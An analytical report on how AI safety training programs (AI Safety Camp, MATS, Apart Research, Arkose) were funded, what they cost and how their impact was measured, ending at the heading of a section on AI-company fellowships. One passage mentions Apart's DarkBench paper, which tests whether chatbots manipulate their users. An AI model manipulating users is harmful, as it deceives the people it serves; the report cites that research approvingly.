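The camp's organizers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which appeared in January 2024. Two of Arb's directors are alumni of the camp and have friends in its community. Sam Holton, who had no connection to the camp, did the main evaluation, but those directors and the camp's organizers could comment on a draft. Holton cites Gavin Leech, one of Arb's founders, as an example of a typical researcher produced by the camp.

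Holton wanted to know how many participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp. A survey of all past participants got 24 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and four respondents called the camp pivotal. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey, so Holton also looked up the careers of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Not counting camp projects, 21 of them had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed course. From this, Holton estimated with 70% confidence that 5–10% of participants become new researchers because of the camp.

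The cost per new researcher is the camp's yearly budget divided by the number of participants who enter the field because of the camp. Holton assumed 100 participants and a budget of either $60,000 or $300,000. The organizers quoted $12,000 to $30,000 as a preliminary result, but that range covers only the two middle cases below. The last column shows the cost if only half of the people Holton counted would have stayed out of the field without the camp.

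| Yearly budget | Share who change course | Cost per new researcher | Cost if half would have joined anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 10% | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $60,000 | 5% | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| $300,000 | 10% | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| $300,000 | 5% | $60,000 | $120,000 |

Halving the effect doubles the cost, so the quoted range becomes $24,000 to $60,000. This case is reasonable to consider because people who apply to an AI safety camp are already interested in AI safety, and Holton had no comparison group of similar people who didn't attend. More pessimistically, if the camp changed nothing for anyone who didn't reply to the survey, it converted 4 of 249 people, or 1.6%, and the cost per researcher would be about $37,000 to $187,000.

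The camp's actual spending gives a narrower range. If the tenth edition had 130 team members, as the ninth did, its $189,000 would have produced 6.5 to 13 new researchers at Holton's rates, at about $14,500 to $29,000 each. The cost per researcher would double if half of them would have become researchers anyway. For comparison, Holton calculated from LTFF's records that a year of training for one person cost $53,000 on average, and that supporting a researcher for a year cost about $80,000. The camp looks cheap beside those figures unless its true effect is well under half of Holton's estimate.

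The 5–10% figure can't settle Habryka's criticism, though, because Holton tracked the fourth to sixth editions, which Habryka did not object to. The research-lead format arrived with the eighth. Holton's team sensibly chose the three earlier editions because they were all online and old enough for careers to have developed. One commenter objected that the camps had differed too much to group together.

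A count of converts also misses people who would have entered the field anyway but did so sooner because of the camp, as many alumni say they did. JJ Hepburn, who later worked at AI Safety Support, thinks the camp brought forward full-time work in the field by at least 18 months. Ariel Gil, whose camp project became the AI Standards Lab, estimates at least a year. These are alumni's own guesses about what would have happened without the camp. But if a year of a researcher's work is worth roughly the $80,000 it costs, a handful of such cases per edition would cover the camp's cost even if it produced no converts.

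The discussion under the study shows how much the result depends on assumptions about what happens after recruitment. A first calculation assumed that each new researcher cost $30,000 and worked for ten years, which gave 333 years of research per $1 million. Discounting later years by 20% a year and counting only half of the recruits as scientists reduced this to about 75 years. A three-year delay before recruits started work would halve that figure.

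Holton also pointed out that new researchers need salaries, a problem that matters most in a bust. If government or industry pays a new researcher's salary, the funder who paid for the camp gets the later research for free. If the same few AI safety funders have to pay it, each new researcher competes with existing ones for money. The organizers conceded a similar point in 2025, writing that the field's bottlenecks had shifted to salaries and managing organizations. Holton still guessed that producing new researchers was the better use of money, but thought the answer should depend on whether a funder had more money than good projects.

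### Does restarting cost more than continuing?

The organizers argue that the camp should stay open even while the field can't employ everyone it trains, because interest in AI risk is growing and money and jobs may return. If the camp is still running then, it can supply people at once. They say that rebuilding it from nothing after the organizers have left for other work would cost more than keeping it going.

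The appeals include a cost for keeping AI Safety Camp going but not for restarting it. In the $15,000 tier of the January 2025 appeal, donations and leftover funds would have paid Ellen and Kralisch $18,000 each. In return, they would have put off finding other jobs, helped ten projects and resumed full editions once grants returned. Keeping the team together would therefore have cost about $36,000, presumably for a year.

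Whether that is a good deal depends on how long the shortage lasts. As an illustration, if a restart took two new organizers six months at the camp's usual $7,000 a month each, it would cost $84,000, and holding on would be cheaper for a shortage of up to two years and four months. If there were only an even chance that anyone would want the camp back, the expected cost of restarting would fall to $42,000, and holding on would be cheaper only for a shortage of up to about 14 months. The ten projects count in favor of holding on. But other programs might take the camp's applicants in the meantime, and a new team might run the camp better.

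If the camp closed, restarting it would be difficult only because it would have lost the organizers' experience and their contacts with possible leads. The project templates and past plans would survive, the camp has no lease, and its software cost about $1,000 in the tenth edition. Linsefors has guessed that, without somebody committed to the camp for the long term, it would have about a 50% chance of ending in any given year. Ellen has filled that role since the start. When Linsefors left after the tenth edition, Kralisch was already in place to take over the research projects, but in late 2025 the camp still lacked a third organizer. The camp can therefore replace individual organizers slowly, as long as somebody stays to train the next one.

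In January 2024, the organizers wrote that the camp would probably end if they failed to raise the money, and a year later they wrote that there was a good chance they would move on. Donors paid both times, so it is unclear how likely a closure was. The closest test was the ninth edition, when Ellen and Linsefors worked without salaries and the camp still grew. It survived because they could afford to go unpaid for several months, but they no longer could by the time of the January 2024 appeal.

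## MATS: growth while other programs ran short

In early 2024, while AI Safety Camp's two organizers worked without salaries, MATS brought nearly 60 people to a renovated inn in Berkeley and gave them offices, meals and regular meetings with a researcher. MATS was also short of money that winter and cut places and stipend money, but it still ran a full residential program. One large difference was that Open Philanthropy, which turned AI Safety Camp down, had been funding MATS since November 2021.

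### How the fellowship works

MATS began as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group. It chooses its mentors before its participants, whom it used to call scholars and now calls fellows. In its winter 2023–24 retrospective on the EA Forum, MATS says it considers how far a mentor's research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts think of that research, and what the mentor would do otherwise. It wants a spread of approaches because some will fail. It also worries that choosing too many mentors of one kind could shift what the whole field works on, since it had about 60 scholars in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers.

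Applicants first choose a broad track, such as theory or policy, and those who advance apply to "streams," each run by one or more mentors. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 got offers, according to MATS's analysis of its own selection process. Mentors differ in how much they decide for their fellows. In the stream led by Anthropic, researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows get about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. Midway through the program, each fellow writes a plan that names a threat from AI and explains how the project would reduce it. The program ends with a symposium where fellows present their work.

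MATS first tried research managers in autumn 2023, with the scholars of one mentor, Ethan Perez. Each week a staff member sent Perez a written report on the scholars' progress and problems. Perez said the reports gave almost all the value of the one-on-one check-ins. The following winter, the median mentor thought the service had saved four hours and was worth $3,000. The saved time is useful because mentors have little to spare, and 95% of them said that taking one more scholar would slow their own projects.

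MATS has published the size of most cohorts:

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Winters 2021–22 and 2022–23 | About 59 in all | No figure found |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 |
| Summer 2024, winters 2024–25 and 2025–26 | About 216 in all | No figure found |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 |
| Autumn 2026 | No figure found | No figure found |

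The two combined figures were calculated by subtraction, using Longterm Wiki's count of 213 scholars in the first five cohorts and MATS's count of 527 alumni when it advertised its autumn 2026 program. If MATS counted people who attended twice only once, the second figure is a little low. The retrospective gives both mentor counts for winter 2023–24. The figures for the other summers come from MATS's *Summer 2022*, *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023), MATS's *Summer 2025* and its summer 2026 program page.

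Between summer 2022 and summer 2026, the number of MATS fellows nearly quadrupled and the number of mentors rose fourteenfold, so the ratio fell from more than four fellows per mentor to 1.2. Some projects have several mentors, so a fellow doesn't necessarily get more attention than before. MATS has had no trouble finding people who want to mentor. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and MATS used 57.

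### The grants

MATS was not a legal entity until 2024, so Open Philanthropy paid other organizations on its behalf. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity, was its fiscal sponsor, meaning it received and administered money for MATS. AI Safety Support paid the stipends. Conjecture, an AI company, provided offices and operations support for an extension in London, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022). Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) describes further funding to Conjecture for the next cohort's extension.

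| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 | Second cohort |
| October 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 | London extension |
| November 2022 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Third cohort |
| April 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | London extension of third cohort |
| June 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort |
| November 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | MATS, jointly with AI Safety Support |
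| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Fifth cohort (winter 2023–24) |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Sixth and seventh cohorts |
| June 2024 | MATS | $3,382,029 | Sixth and seventh cohorts |
| October 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Extension for up to 10 mentors and scholars |
| 2025 | MATS | $2,321,550 | Research projects, winter 2024–25 |
| May 2025 | MATS | About $23.6 million | General support for two years |

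Most of these figures come directly from Open Philanthropy. The April 2022 and October 2024 figures come from copies of its grant descriptions on Longterm Wiki, in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)* and an entry on the extension. The table omits at least two grants of unknown size, one from November 2021 and one that Open Philanthropy made to BERI for the fourth cohort.

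Open Philanthropy lists two 2024 grants for MATS's sixth and seventh cohorts. *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) gives $3,382,029, and *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) gives $2,381,609. MATS's *Financial Transparency*, a list of its donations since 2024, includes two payments from Open Philanthropy that year, $3,000,000 and $382,029, which add up exactly to the first amount. AI Safety Support handled stipends, so the grant to AI Safety Support was probably separate money. Open Philanthropy doesn't say this explicitly, so it is safer not to add the two grants together.

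The largest grant, $23.6 million, is also the least well documented. The figure comes from a third-party listing of Open Philanthropy's grants. MATS's own list supports it, showing a payment of $11,823,980 from Open Philanthropy on 23 July 2025. Twice that is $23,647,960, so the payment looks like the first of two yearly installments. MATS lists no second installment, but it lists no cash donations at all for 2026, so the list may be out of date.

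Open Philanthropy dates its support for MATS's third cohort to November 2022, the month FTX failed and Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments. It may have approved the money before the pause, promised it earlier or treated it as urgent. Whatever the reason, MATS had money for its next cohort when many other programs were looking for a new funder.

MATS became more dependent on Open Philanthropy as it grew. In 2024, about 65% of its listed cash donations came directly from Open Philanthropy. In 2025, the share was 96% ($20.0 million of $20.9 million), counting gifts from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. The next largest donor, BERI, gave $450,000.

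### What the shortage of 2023 cost

In October 2023 MATS asked donors on Manifund for $1 million and raised about $290,000, of which about $190,000 paid for the 8.5 extra places in the winter cohort. The shortfall affected how many people came and what they got, but it doesn't seem to have delayed the program. Scholars worked in Berkeley from 8 January to 15 March 2024, a normal winter schedule.

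The mentors wanted more scholars than MATS could afford, so MATS decided how many each mentor got based on how much it thought one more would add. An experienced mentor might get four scholars before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor might get a first scholar before an experienced mentor got an eighth.

MATS also cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, or $4,800 a month, which let it take 63 scholars instead of about 45. In a survey, former scholars had said they would have come for $2,160 a month on average. The new rate would have satisfied 85% of them, and 35% would have come for no stipend at all. MATS knew that the survey missed anyone who had stayed away because the old stipend was too low. It had heard of one person who didn't apply because of the lower rate. There may have been others, and people with dependents or without savings seem the most likely to have been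 deterred.

MATS also saved money before the main program started. Neel Nanda, a mentor who studies the inner workings of AI models, ran a month of remote training and used it to choose scholars. MATS paid 24 of the trainees $4,800, but another 15 took part unpaid because there was no money for them. MATS also bought programming tests so that mentors wouldn't have to screen out weak coders. It could afford tests for only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application to decide who should take one. One mentor spent time choosing applicants before learning that the tests were available only where really necessary.

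Scholars ran into the shortage again when the main program ended. They could apply to continue for 16 weeks, but MATS's decision depended partly on whether they had found their own funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) or Open Philanthropy. MATS treated an outside grant as a second opinion on the research. This made sense while outside funders were paying for most good proposals, but less so after LTFF ran short. MATS accepted 72% of the 50 scholars who applied. Over the course of the program, more scholars came to see funding as an obstacle to a career in the field, while obstacles such as finding a mentor shrank.

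Funding still limited MATS a year later. Before the winter 2024–25 cohort started, Kidd's *MATS is fundraising for Summer 2025 and could support more scholars* asked for donations to add mentors and scholars to a program about half a year away.

### What two years of general support changed

Funding one cohort at a time created a circular problem. The number of scholars depended on the funding, and MATS wrote that the funding depended somewhat on funders' enthusiasm for that cohort's mentors. So MATS had to find mentors before it knew how many scholars each would get. The grants could also come late. Open Philanthropy dates its grant to BERI to November 2023 and made its grant to AI Safety Support for the winter cohort the same month. Scholars were due in Berkeley on 8 January. MATS may have known about the grants sooner, since official award dates can trail the decision.

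MATS called its approach "greedy" and said it was unlikely to save much money for a future cohort if it could pay for another scholar now, since even the applicants it narrowly rejected were generally quite talented. This approach trains more people in a good year but leaves less money for the next bad one. At the end of 2024, MATS had net assets of $3.4 million, against $2.9 million of spending that year, according to tax-filing figures on Siviq, a site with data on nonprofits. Its runway was probably shorter than the year or more these figures suggest, because about $1.6 million had arrived in November and December, just before a cohort that began on 6 January, and the spending figure probably leaves out stipends that AI Safety Support paid.

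An organization with two years of general support can hire permanent staff, recruit mentors for more than one cohort, and promise fellows money beyond the end of a program. MATS has since done all three, though it rarely attributes this to the grant.

MATS has certainly hired. Its job advertisement *Head of People* puts the staff at about 45 and describes a change from "a small, scrappy team to a durable institution". MATS was also looking for a chief operating officer and a lead recruiter. The advertisement doesn't mention the grant. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, says explicitly that it is using a similar award to grow: $50 million from Coefficient Giving, also for two years. It had ten jobs open.

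Mentors can now apply further ahead. In the second half of 2026, MATS was taking mentor applications for both its winter and summer 2027 cohorts. This is only modest evidence that MATS now commits to mentors sooner, because applying doesn't guarantee a place and there is no good record of how early mentors got firm answers before 2025.

The program has become longer, but general support can explain only part of the increase. The program lasted eight weeks in summer 2023 and about ten the following winter, when MATS still depended on grants for single cohorts. It will last 12 weeks from January 2027. The stipend for that cohort is $6,400 a month, or $40 an hour by the method MATS used in 2023. MATS has taken about three years to reverse the stipend cut, and after inflation, fellows will still get less than in summer 2023.

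The extension has changed more, growing from 16 weeks to at least six months. MATS now arranges the money itself, so fellows no longer have to apply to LTFF while finishing their projects. In 2026 each fellow got $7,680 a month for stipend and housing and up to $8,000 a month for computing. That comes to about $94,000 over six months, more than twice Kidd's figure for an additional fellow in the main program. If 80 people from one cohort continued for six months and used their full computing budgets, they would cost $7.5 million, which a program would find hard to promise on a grant for a single cohort. This change also began earlier, as Open Philanthropy's October 2024 grant already paid for an extension.

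The grant didn't cover all of MATS's plans. In MATS's appeal for 2026, Kidd called it "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but asked for more money to hold a third fellowship each year, expand cohorts to 120 and start a residency of one to two years. The larger summer cohort and the third fellowship both went ahead, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* dates the latter from 28 September to 4 December. The residency doesn't seem to have opened. Three cohorts of 120 would cost $14.7 million a year at $40,800 a fellow, before fixed costs and extensions, while half of the 2025 grant is $11.8 million. MATS must have had other money for this growth, but it hasn't published the source. By 2026 it no longer saw money as the field's main limit. MATS's *Founding & Field-Building* says funding is growing faster than organizations' ability to use it.

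The general support grant also ends in May 2027, if its two years run from the award, and MATS plans to start its next summer cohort on 1 June. Fellows' applications for that cohort open on 17 December 2026. A renewal may already be in place, but none is public. The longer grant makes sudden shortages less frequent but potentially much worse. If the funder withdrew, MATS would have a much larger payroll to cover than it had in 2023, and its other donors gave less than $900,000 in 2025.

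### Did the money or the quality come first?

Steady money may have made MATS good, or MATS may have found it easy to raise money because it was already good. If steady money made the difference, two years of support might greatly improve a program like AI Safety Camp. If MATS was already good, the same grant might make a weaker program larger without making it better.

Some evidence suggests that the money came first. Open Philanthropy committed about $1 million to the second cohort in April 2022, before MATS had run a full-scale program, so it can't have been rewarding a long record. The 2023 funding shortage also led MATS to cut things that plausibly affect quality, such as the coding tests and the number of scholars working with the best mentors.

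But MATS also had well-regarded mentors from early on. Its seven mentors in summer 2022 came from organizations including OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center, at a time when its grants covered one cohort each. MATS says such mentors helped it raise money. Participants' ratings also barely changed. Scholars in the constrained winter of 2023–24 gave MATS 9.2 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. Kidd reported an average of 9.4 for the last program before the 2026 appeal, presumably summer 2025. These scores are weak evidence, because there is little room to improve on 9.2 and people who didn't get a place couldn't give a rating. Still, they are consistent with good mentors attracting the first grants and the grants then mainly paying for more places. The extension is the most likely real improvement in quality, since it gives fellows much longer to finish their research.

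Comparing MATS with AI Safety Camp can't show whether steady funding improves training, because the programs also differ in their mentors, hours, selectivity and location. A better test would compare fellows who had the same mentor before and after May 2025, matched on the strength of their applications. If steady funding helps, the later fellows should do better after the same number of years. MATS's alumni survey is too small for this comparison, with only six respondents whose latest cohort was the main winter 2023–24 program. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish, and successful alumni are more likely to answer. MATS centralized its application review in summer 2026, so a change in results after that could come from better selection.

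Open Philanthropy may already have evidence of how MATS compared with other programs before MATS had steady money. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy ranked past grants to set a new funding bar, and its April 2022 grant to MATS should have been among them. A high rank would mean that MATS already stood out to its funder. If MATS ranked about the same as programs that later lost their funding, luck and timing would explain more of its growth.

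## Apart Research and Arkose: two shortfalls in 2025

In spring 2025, around the time Open Philanthropy awarded MATS about $23.6 million, two much smaller organizations asked the public for money to stay open. Apart Research sought $954,800 to run its hackathons and remote fellowship for a year. Arkose, which held one-to-one calls with experienced machine-learning researchers, sought at least $200,000. Together, the two requests came to about a twentieth of MATS's award. Apart survived with about half the staff it had budgeted for, but Arkose closed.

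### How Apart planned for growth

Apart Research selects people by the work they produce. Anyone can enter one of its weekend hackathons and submit a short research report. Those who write the best reports can join the Studio, a four-week program, to turn their idea into a research proposal. The strongest go on to a remote fellowship of three to six months, with a project manager, computing and help in writing a paper. By design, most people don't reach the fellowship. According to Apart's figures from November 2025, a hackathon costs about $40 per participant, a Studio place about $1,000 and a fellowship about $5,000, so Apart spends larger sums only on people whose work it has already seen. The format also suits people who can't leave a job or move to Berkeley. Apart's leaders estimated that 30–40% of hackathon participants were mid-career technical workers.

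The fellowship grew from 17 fellows in the first quarter of 2024 to 35 in the third. Late that year, Apart Research was trying to raise money for all of 2025 and 2026. By spring it had raised about $680,000 over the previous 12 months, and its budget for the next 12 was 40% higher. Pay for eight full-time staff made up $691,200 of that budget, or about 72%. Another $156,000 was for running the programs, mostly travel to conferences. The remaining $107,600 covered software, an office and the fees of Ashgro, the organization that handled Apart's accounts and legal status. Apart's existing money would run out in June, and it gave itself three weeks to replace that money.

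With so much of the budget going to salaries, donors were mainly buying time, as the milestones in Apart Research's appeal on Manifund make plain:

| Total raised | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $120,000 | Some automated work, with cuts to staff and all programs |
| $238,700 | Three months of research and events |
| $477,400 | Research and events until the end of 2025 |
| $954,800 | A full year, into 2026 |

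Apart's leaders were unusually open about how this had happened. They had been confident of a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) because they had exceeded what they promised for the previous one. They said the LTFF manager who assessed their application gave it the second-highest rating of any that manager handled. The fund still rejected it because the request was too large and the fund was short of money, as it had been in 2023. Open Philanthropy had given Apart a few small grants over the years. Apart's leaders called these pivotal, but they had hoped for more and felt they rarely got a chance to answer the funder's doubts before it decided. Replies also came late, which is partly why the appeal was so rushed.

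Apart's leaders also blamed themselves. Funding had risen in 2023 and again in 2024, and they had planned the organization's size assuming it would keep rising. They had also expected funders to give more as AI advanced and safety work became more urgent. They later thought Apart might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer, but they weren't sure, given how fast AI was moving.

A three-year income trend is a poor guide to future income when a few funders supply most of the money. Apart's general support grants ranged from about $90,000 to $400,000. A $400,000 grant would have been 59% of everything Apart raised in the year before the appeal, so a single refusal could undo several years of growth.

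Apart's leaders said they had enough money from companies and foundations for specific research projects, but they couldn't spend it on hackathons or the staff who ran them. To fund those, they depended on Open Philanthropy, LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

### What Apart raised and what it became

The campaign began slowly. Early on, Manifund showed $346, and Apart would receive nothing through the site until pledges there reached $10,000. The only total on record is $619,921, or 65% of the goal, which would have paid for nearly eight months of the planned budget. It is unclear whether that total includes grants that were already on their way.

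During the campaign, Apart's co-founder, Esben Kran, became chairman of the board and stayed on as interim chief executive while looking for a successor. Kran was also building Seldon, a for-profit company that Apart described to a supporter as a sister organization. Jaime Raldúa, previously Apart's research engineer, later took over as chief executive.

By November 2025, Apart had about four full-time staff, half the number in the spring budget. It was still running hackathons, including one that month with BlueDot Impact that drew more than 1,000 people, its largest so far. Between the appeal and November, its count of hackathon participants rose from 3,500 to 5,000, while its count of people who had been through the Studio rose only from 40 to 45 and its count of fellows stayed at 105. Apart may not have updated the fellow count. But it wrote that it couldn't support all its qualified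 applicants, and that with more capacity it would have had a second paper at that year's main NeurIPS conference. The shortage seems to have hurt the later stages most, where each participant needs a lot of staff time.

Apart has since recovered, and its *About* page listed eight staff in October 2026. Five were researchers or engineers, one coordinated hackathons and one led the fellowship. Only Raldúa remained from the six staff members named in the 2025 appeal, though the former research director was still an adviser. Apart's emphasis has also changed, and it now describes its research as focused on harmful manipulation by advanced AI.

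In 2025, Apart's leaders said that groups with a single technical agenda found it easier to raise money, but that choosing topics to appeal to funders would go against Apart's purpose of exploring neglected ones. A year later, Apart had a main agenda of its own. It hasn't said that money was the reason, and there is a good scientific reason, since its best-known paper, *DarkBench*, tests whether chatbots manipulate their users. Still, a funding shortage can change what a program does even if the program survives.

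Apart's training programs are also growing again. It has counted more than 8,700 hackathon participants, and its *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) is scheduled for 11–13 December. It also runs fellowships with partners. One, announced in Apart's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis*, offered part-time research with Atlas Computing on the security of AI-written code.

### Arkose's calls and its closure

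Arkose wanted to bring in people who already knew how to do research. A professor or an experienced engineer can contribute quickly and may later lead a team, and the field is short of such people. Each week Arkose emailed 200 to 500 machine-learning professionals, many of whom had published at the leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), to invite them to book a call. About 2.3% responded. Others came through referrals from groups such as MATS and 80,000 Hours.

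A typical call lasted 37 minutes, and 96% of people had only one. Arkose's caller explained why AI might cause a catastrophe, looked for overlap with the person's research and suggested grants, jobs or reading. Arkose could then introduce the person to one of 41 experts. It would also check later on the goals that 114 people set themselves.

Vael Gates, a former postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, founded Arkose with money from SFF, which gave it $683,000 in mid-2023. The calls began that December. Gates moved to the research nonprofit FAR.AI in mid-2024, and Victoria Brook took over.

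Apart was counting on rapid growth, but Brook planned to expand Arkose slowly, partly because a careless call could put a senior researcher off AI safety. Arkose cost about $25,000 a month to run. In its first request on Manifund, written when it had held 223 calls, it predicted that SFF's money would last until May or June 2025. It asked for at least $75,000, enough for three months, and said $300,000 would cover a year. Its only new income in the previous 12 months had been a $10,000 speculation grant from SFF.

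On 8 May 2025, Arkose (2025) appealed again, in a post whose title said it might close but that readers could help. The EA Forum version was first titled "Arkose is closing", but Arkose changed this after a reader pointed out that it sounded final. Arkose also followed another reader's suggestion to raise the money on Manifund.

Arkose now wanted at least $200,000, which together with its remaining funds would pay for another year. If its costs hadn't changed, it must still have had about $100,000, or four months' spending. Brook had nonetheless warned that Arkose would have to start winding down within weeks. One person on Manifund offered $8,000 if the total came close to the minimum. Arkose later marked the project as no longer requesting funding.

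Arkose had reached 311 people by June 2025, according to its final notice, *Arkose is Closing*. Over the previous year it had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and several minor ones. Its staff could have tried to redesign the organization to suit those funders, but they had little money left and almost no feedback, so they decided to close. They expected the website's lists of papers, jobs and researchers to stay online, with fewer updates.

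### How good was the evidence of impact?

Arkose's main claim was that 78% of the professionals it spoke to said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But Arkose noted in a footnote that only 52% gave feedback, so about 126 people reported this effect, or 41% of everyone it called. The true share is probably between 41% and 78%, since people who found the call useless are less likely to give feedback.

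They also filled it in right after the call, when they could only guess what they would do next. Among 115 early responses, the most common guess was an acceleration of one to three months. Arkose sent a second form after six months, which is a much better test, but only 12 people had answered it when Arkose made its first Manifund request. Five had applied for a job because of the call, and three had done research they wouldn't otherwise have done. A forum reader later asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or publications. Arkose answered that privacy made it hard to share individual successes, and it never published a count of people who had entered the field.

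Arkose put its cost at about $1,000 per call, but this assumed 300 calls a year, and it had been managing about 200. The $693,000 from SFF works out to about $2,200 for each of 311 people, or $1,900 if $100,000 was left at the end. Either way, Arkose spent roughly $5,000 for each person who reported an acceleration.

If each of them gained two months, the cost would be about $2,500 per month gained, compared with about $6,700 a month based on Holton's figure of $80,000 to support a researcher for a year. The survey doesn't show whether "two months" means two months of full-time research, which would make Arkose look like a bargain, or that a busy professor read some papers two months earlier, which would make it look much worse.

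The approach seemed to be getting harder. The response rate to emails fell from 2.9% under Gates to 1.7% under Brook. Arkose thought this was because it had contacted the most promising people first, and because Brook worked from Britain, so Americans could only take calls in the morning. The share of calls that came from cold emails also fell, from 66% to 58% by the end. These calls were the most likely to make a difference, because nearly half of the people they reached had known nothing about AI safety.

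Apart also relied on participants' own reports, one of which can be checked against its count of job placements. Hackathon participants in 2023 reported a shift of 9.15 percentage points toward working on AI safety, according to an earlier funding request by Apart Research. If that were a real change in the probability of such a career, 3,500 participants would eventually produce about 320 extra people in the field. By spring 2025, Apart had counted 26 job placements. That count is surely too low, because many participants were recent and Apart admits that it tracked people at its local sites poorly, but the true number would have to be about 12 times as high to match the reported shift.

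Apart was about two and a half years old and, as far as the record shows, had never raised more than about $680,000 in a year. It had therefore spent at most roughly $1.7 million, or $65,000 per placement. If half of the people placed would have found similar jobs anyway, the figure doubles to $130,000. That is more than the estimates for AI Safety Camp, which run from $6,000 to $120,000 per new researcher under similar assumptions. The comparison is a little unfair to Apart because the money also paid for research, though it is also a little generous because some placements were at employers such as AI for Animals that aren't mainly concerned with AI safety.

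The research is Apart's best evidence, because outsiders judged it. Its teams had published 22 peer-reviewed papers by spring 2025, and ICLR had chosen two of them for talks, which go to the top 1.8% of accepted papers. These papers show that people in the program did good work, but it is harder to say whether they would have done it elsewhere. Apart says a hackathon was largely why one participant, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Luke Marks, now a research fellow at Anthropic, credits the fellowship with saving 1.5 to 2 years. Apart chose these stories for its fundraising, so they are unlikely to be typical.

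### Why Apart could raise money from the public

More people had a reason to give to Apart than to Arkose. Thousands had spent a weekend at one of Apart's events, and its donation page had 36 testimonials. One person gave about $300 after taking part in a hackathon and wrote a forum post asking how the organization had got into such trouble. Arkose had spoken to 311 people, nearly all of them once, for about half an hour. Many had never heard of AI safety before the call and probably didn't read the forums where Arkose asked for help.

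Apart could also use almost any amount. Each extra $80,000 or so paid for another month, and donors could see from the milestones what partial success would achieve. Arkose set a minimum of $200,000. This protected donors from paying for a program that closed anyway, but it meant that the first $8,000 achieved nothing unless others gave another $192,000. The earlier minimum of $75,000 would have been easier to reach, but it would have paid for only three months in which to look for more funding.

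Apart was also better prepared. It launched its campaign with an impact report and a donation page, whereas Arkose set up its second Manifund project only after a reader suggested it in a comment on the post announcing Arkose's closure.

A few large donors must have supplied most of the $619,921, since participants alone could have raised it only if all 3,500 had given about $177 each. Apart doesn't seem to have published a list of donors. The testimonials may have persuaded the large donors, or those donors may have been grantmakers who already knew Apart's work and would have helped without a public campaign.

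### Do lean years remove the weaker programs?

Some people think funding shortages are good for a field. When money is plentiful, funders support many programs because their ideas are promising, and they have little reason to end merely adequate grants. A shortage makes funders compare programs. The weakest programs close, their staff move to better ones, and each additional dollar does more good. On this view, if a program can't convince any of several independent funders, its closure is probably no great loss.

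Arkose fits this account in some ways. SFF gave it $683,000 before it had held any of these calls. Two years later, when funders could judge it on about 300 calls, none would pay for another year. It is hard to change a senior researcher's direction with one conversation, and Arkose itself had listed the possibility that its model was "below funding bar, even when well executed" among the main ways it could fail.

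But several funders had told Arkose that it was close to their bar, so they probably thought it nearly as good as some programs they funded. Several refusals are also weaker evidence than they seem if the funders consult each other or share evaluators, as happened with AI Safety Camp.

Apart is harder for the theory to explain. If its leaders' account is right, LTFF rejected one of its manager's favorite applications only because the grant was too big. In a shortage like this, expensive programs lose funding whether or not they are weak. LTFF could have confirmed or corrected the account by publishing its ratings, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

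Apart's leaders also pointed out that most investors offered early shares in Amazon and Airbnb declined, and that grantmakers repeatedly rejected Katalin Karikó, whose research later made mRNA vaccines possible. These examples show that experts can be badly wrong, but not how often, because people rarely remember the rejected projects that went on to fail.

Open Philanthropy, by contrast, was not short of money. If it had thought Apart and Arkose were as good as MATS, it could easily have funded both. So its decisions reflect either a judgment that they were worse or a lack of staff time to find out. Apart's leaders suspected the latter, and said that grantmakers were usually enthusiastic after a proper conversation. Applicants tend to think this, but Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team is small and can't look closely at every request for a few hundred thousand dollars.

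The two cases support the theory's critics more than its defenders. Apart nearly closed despite a high rating and well-regarded papers, and the evidence on Arkose is too limited to show whether the field lost something valuable. The shortage favored the organization that could reach donors quickly and use partial funding. These abilities may correlate somewhat with quality, since good hackathons produce grateful participants, but such a shortage disadvantages programs whose beneficiaries are few, senior or new to the field.

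The funders could have given better feedback with little effort. When a forum reader asked why the funders had said no, Arkose could only guess that they worried about putting off senior researchers. If that was the reason, Arkose might have addressed the concern with recordings or outside reviews of its calls. If the funders doubted that a single call could change a career, Arkose would have needed a different program, and its staff could have decided whether to run one.

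## Fellowships paid for by AI companies

In spring 2025, while Apart and Arkose were asking the public for money, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, started a fellowship funded from its own budget. The program has since grown from about a dozen people to more than 200, and OpenAI has started its own fellowship. But a company can change its plans quickly and may stop needing the people it trains.

### From a dozen fellows to more than 200

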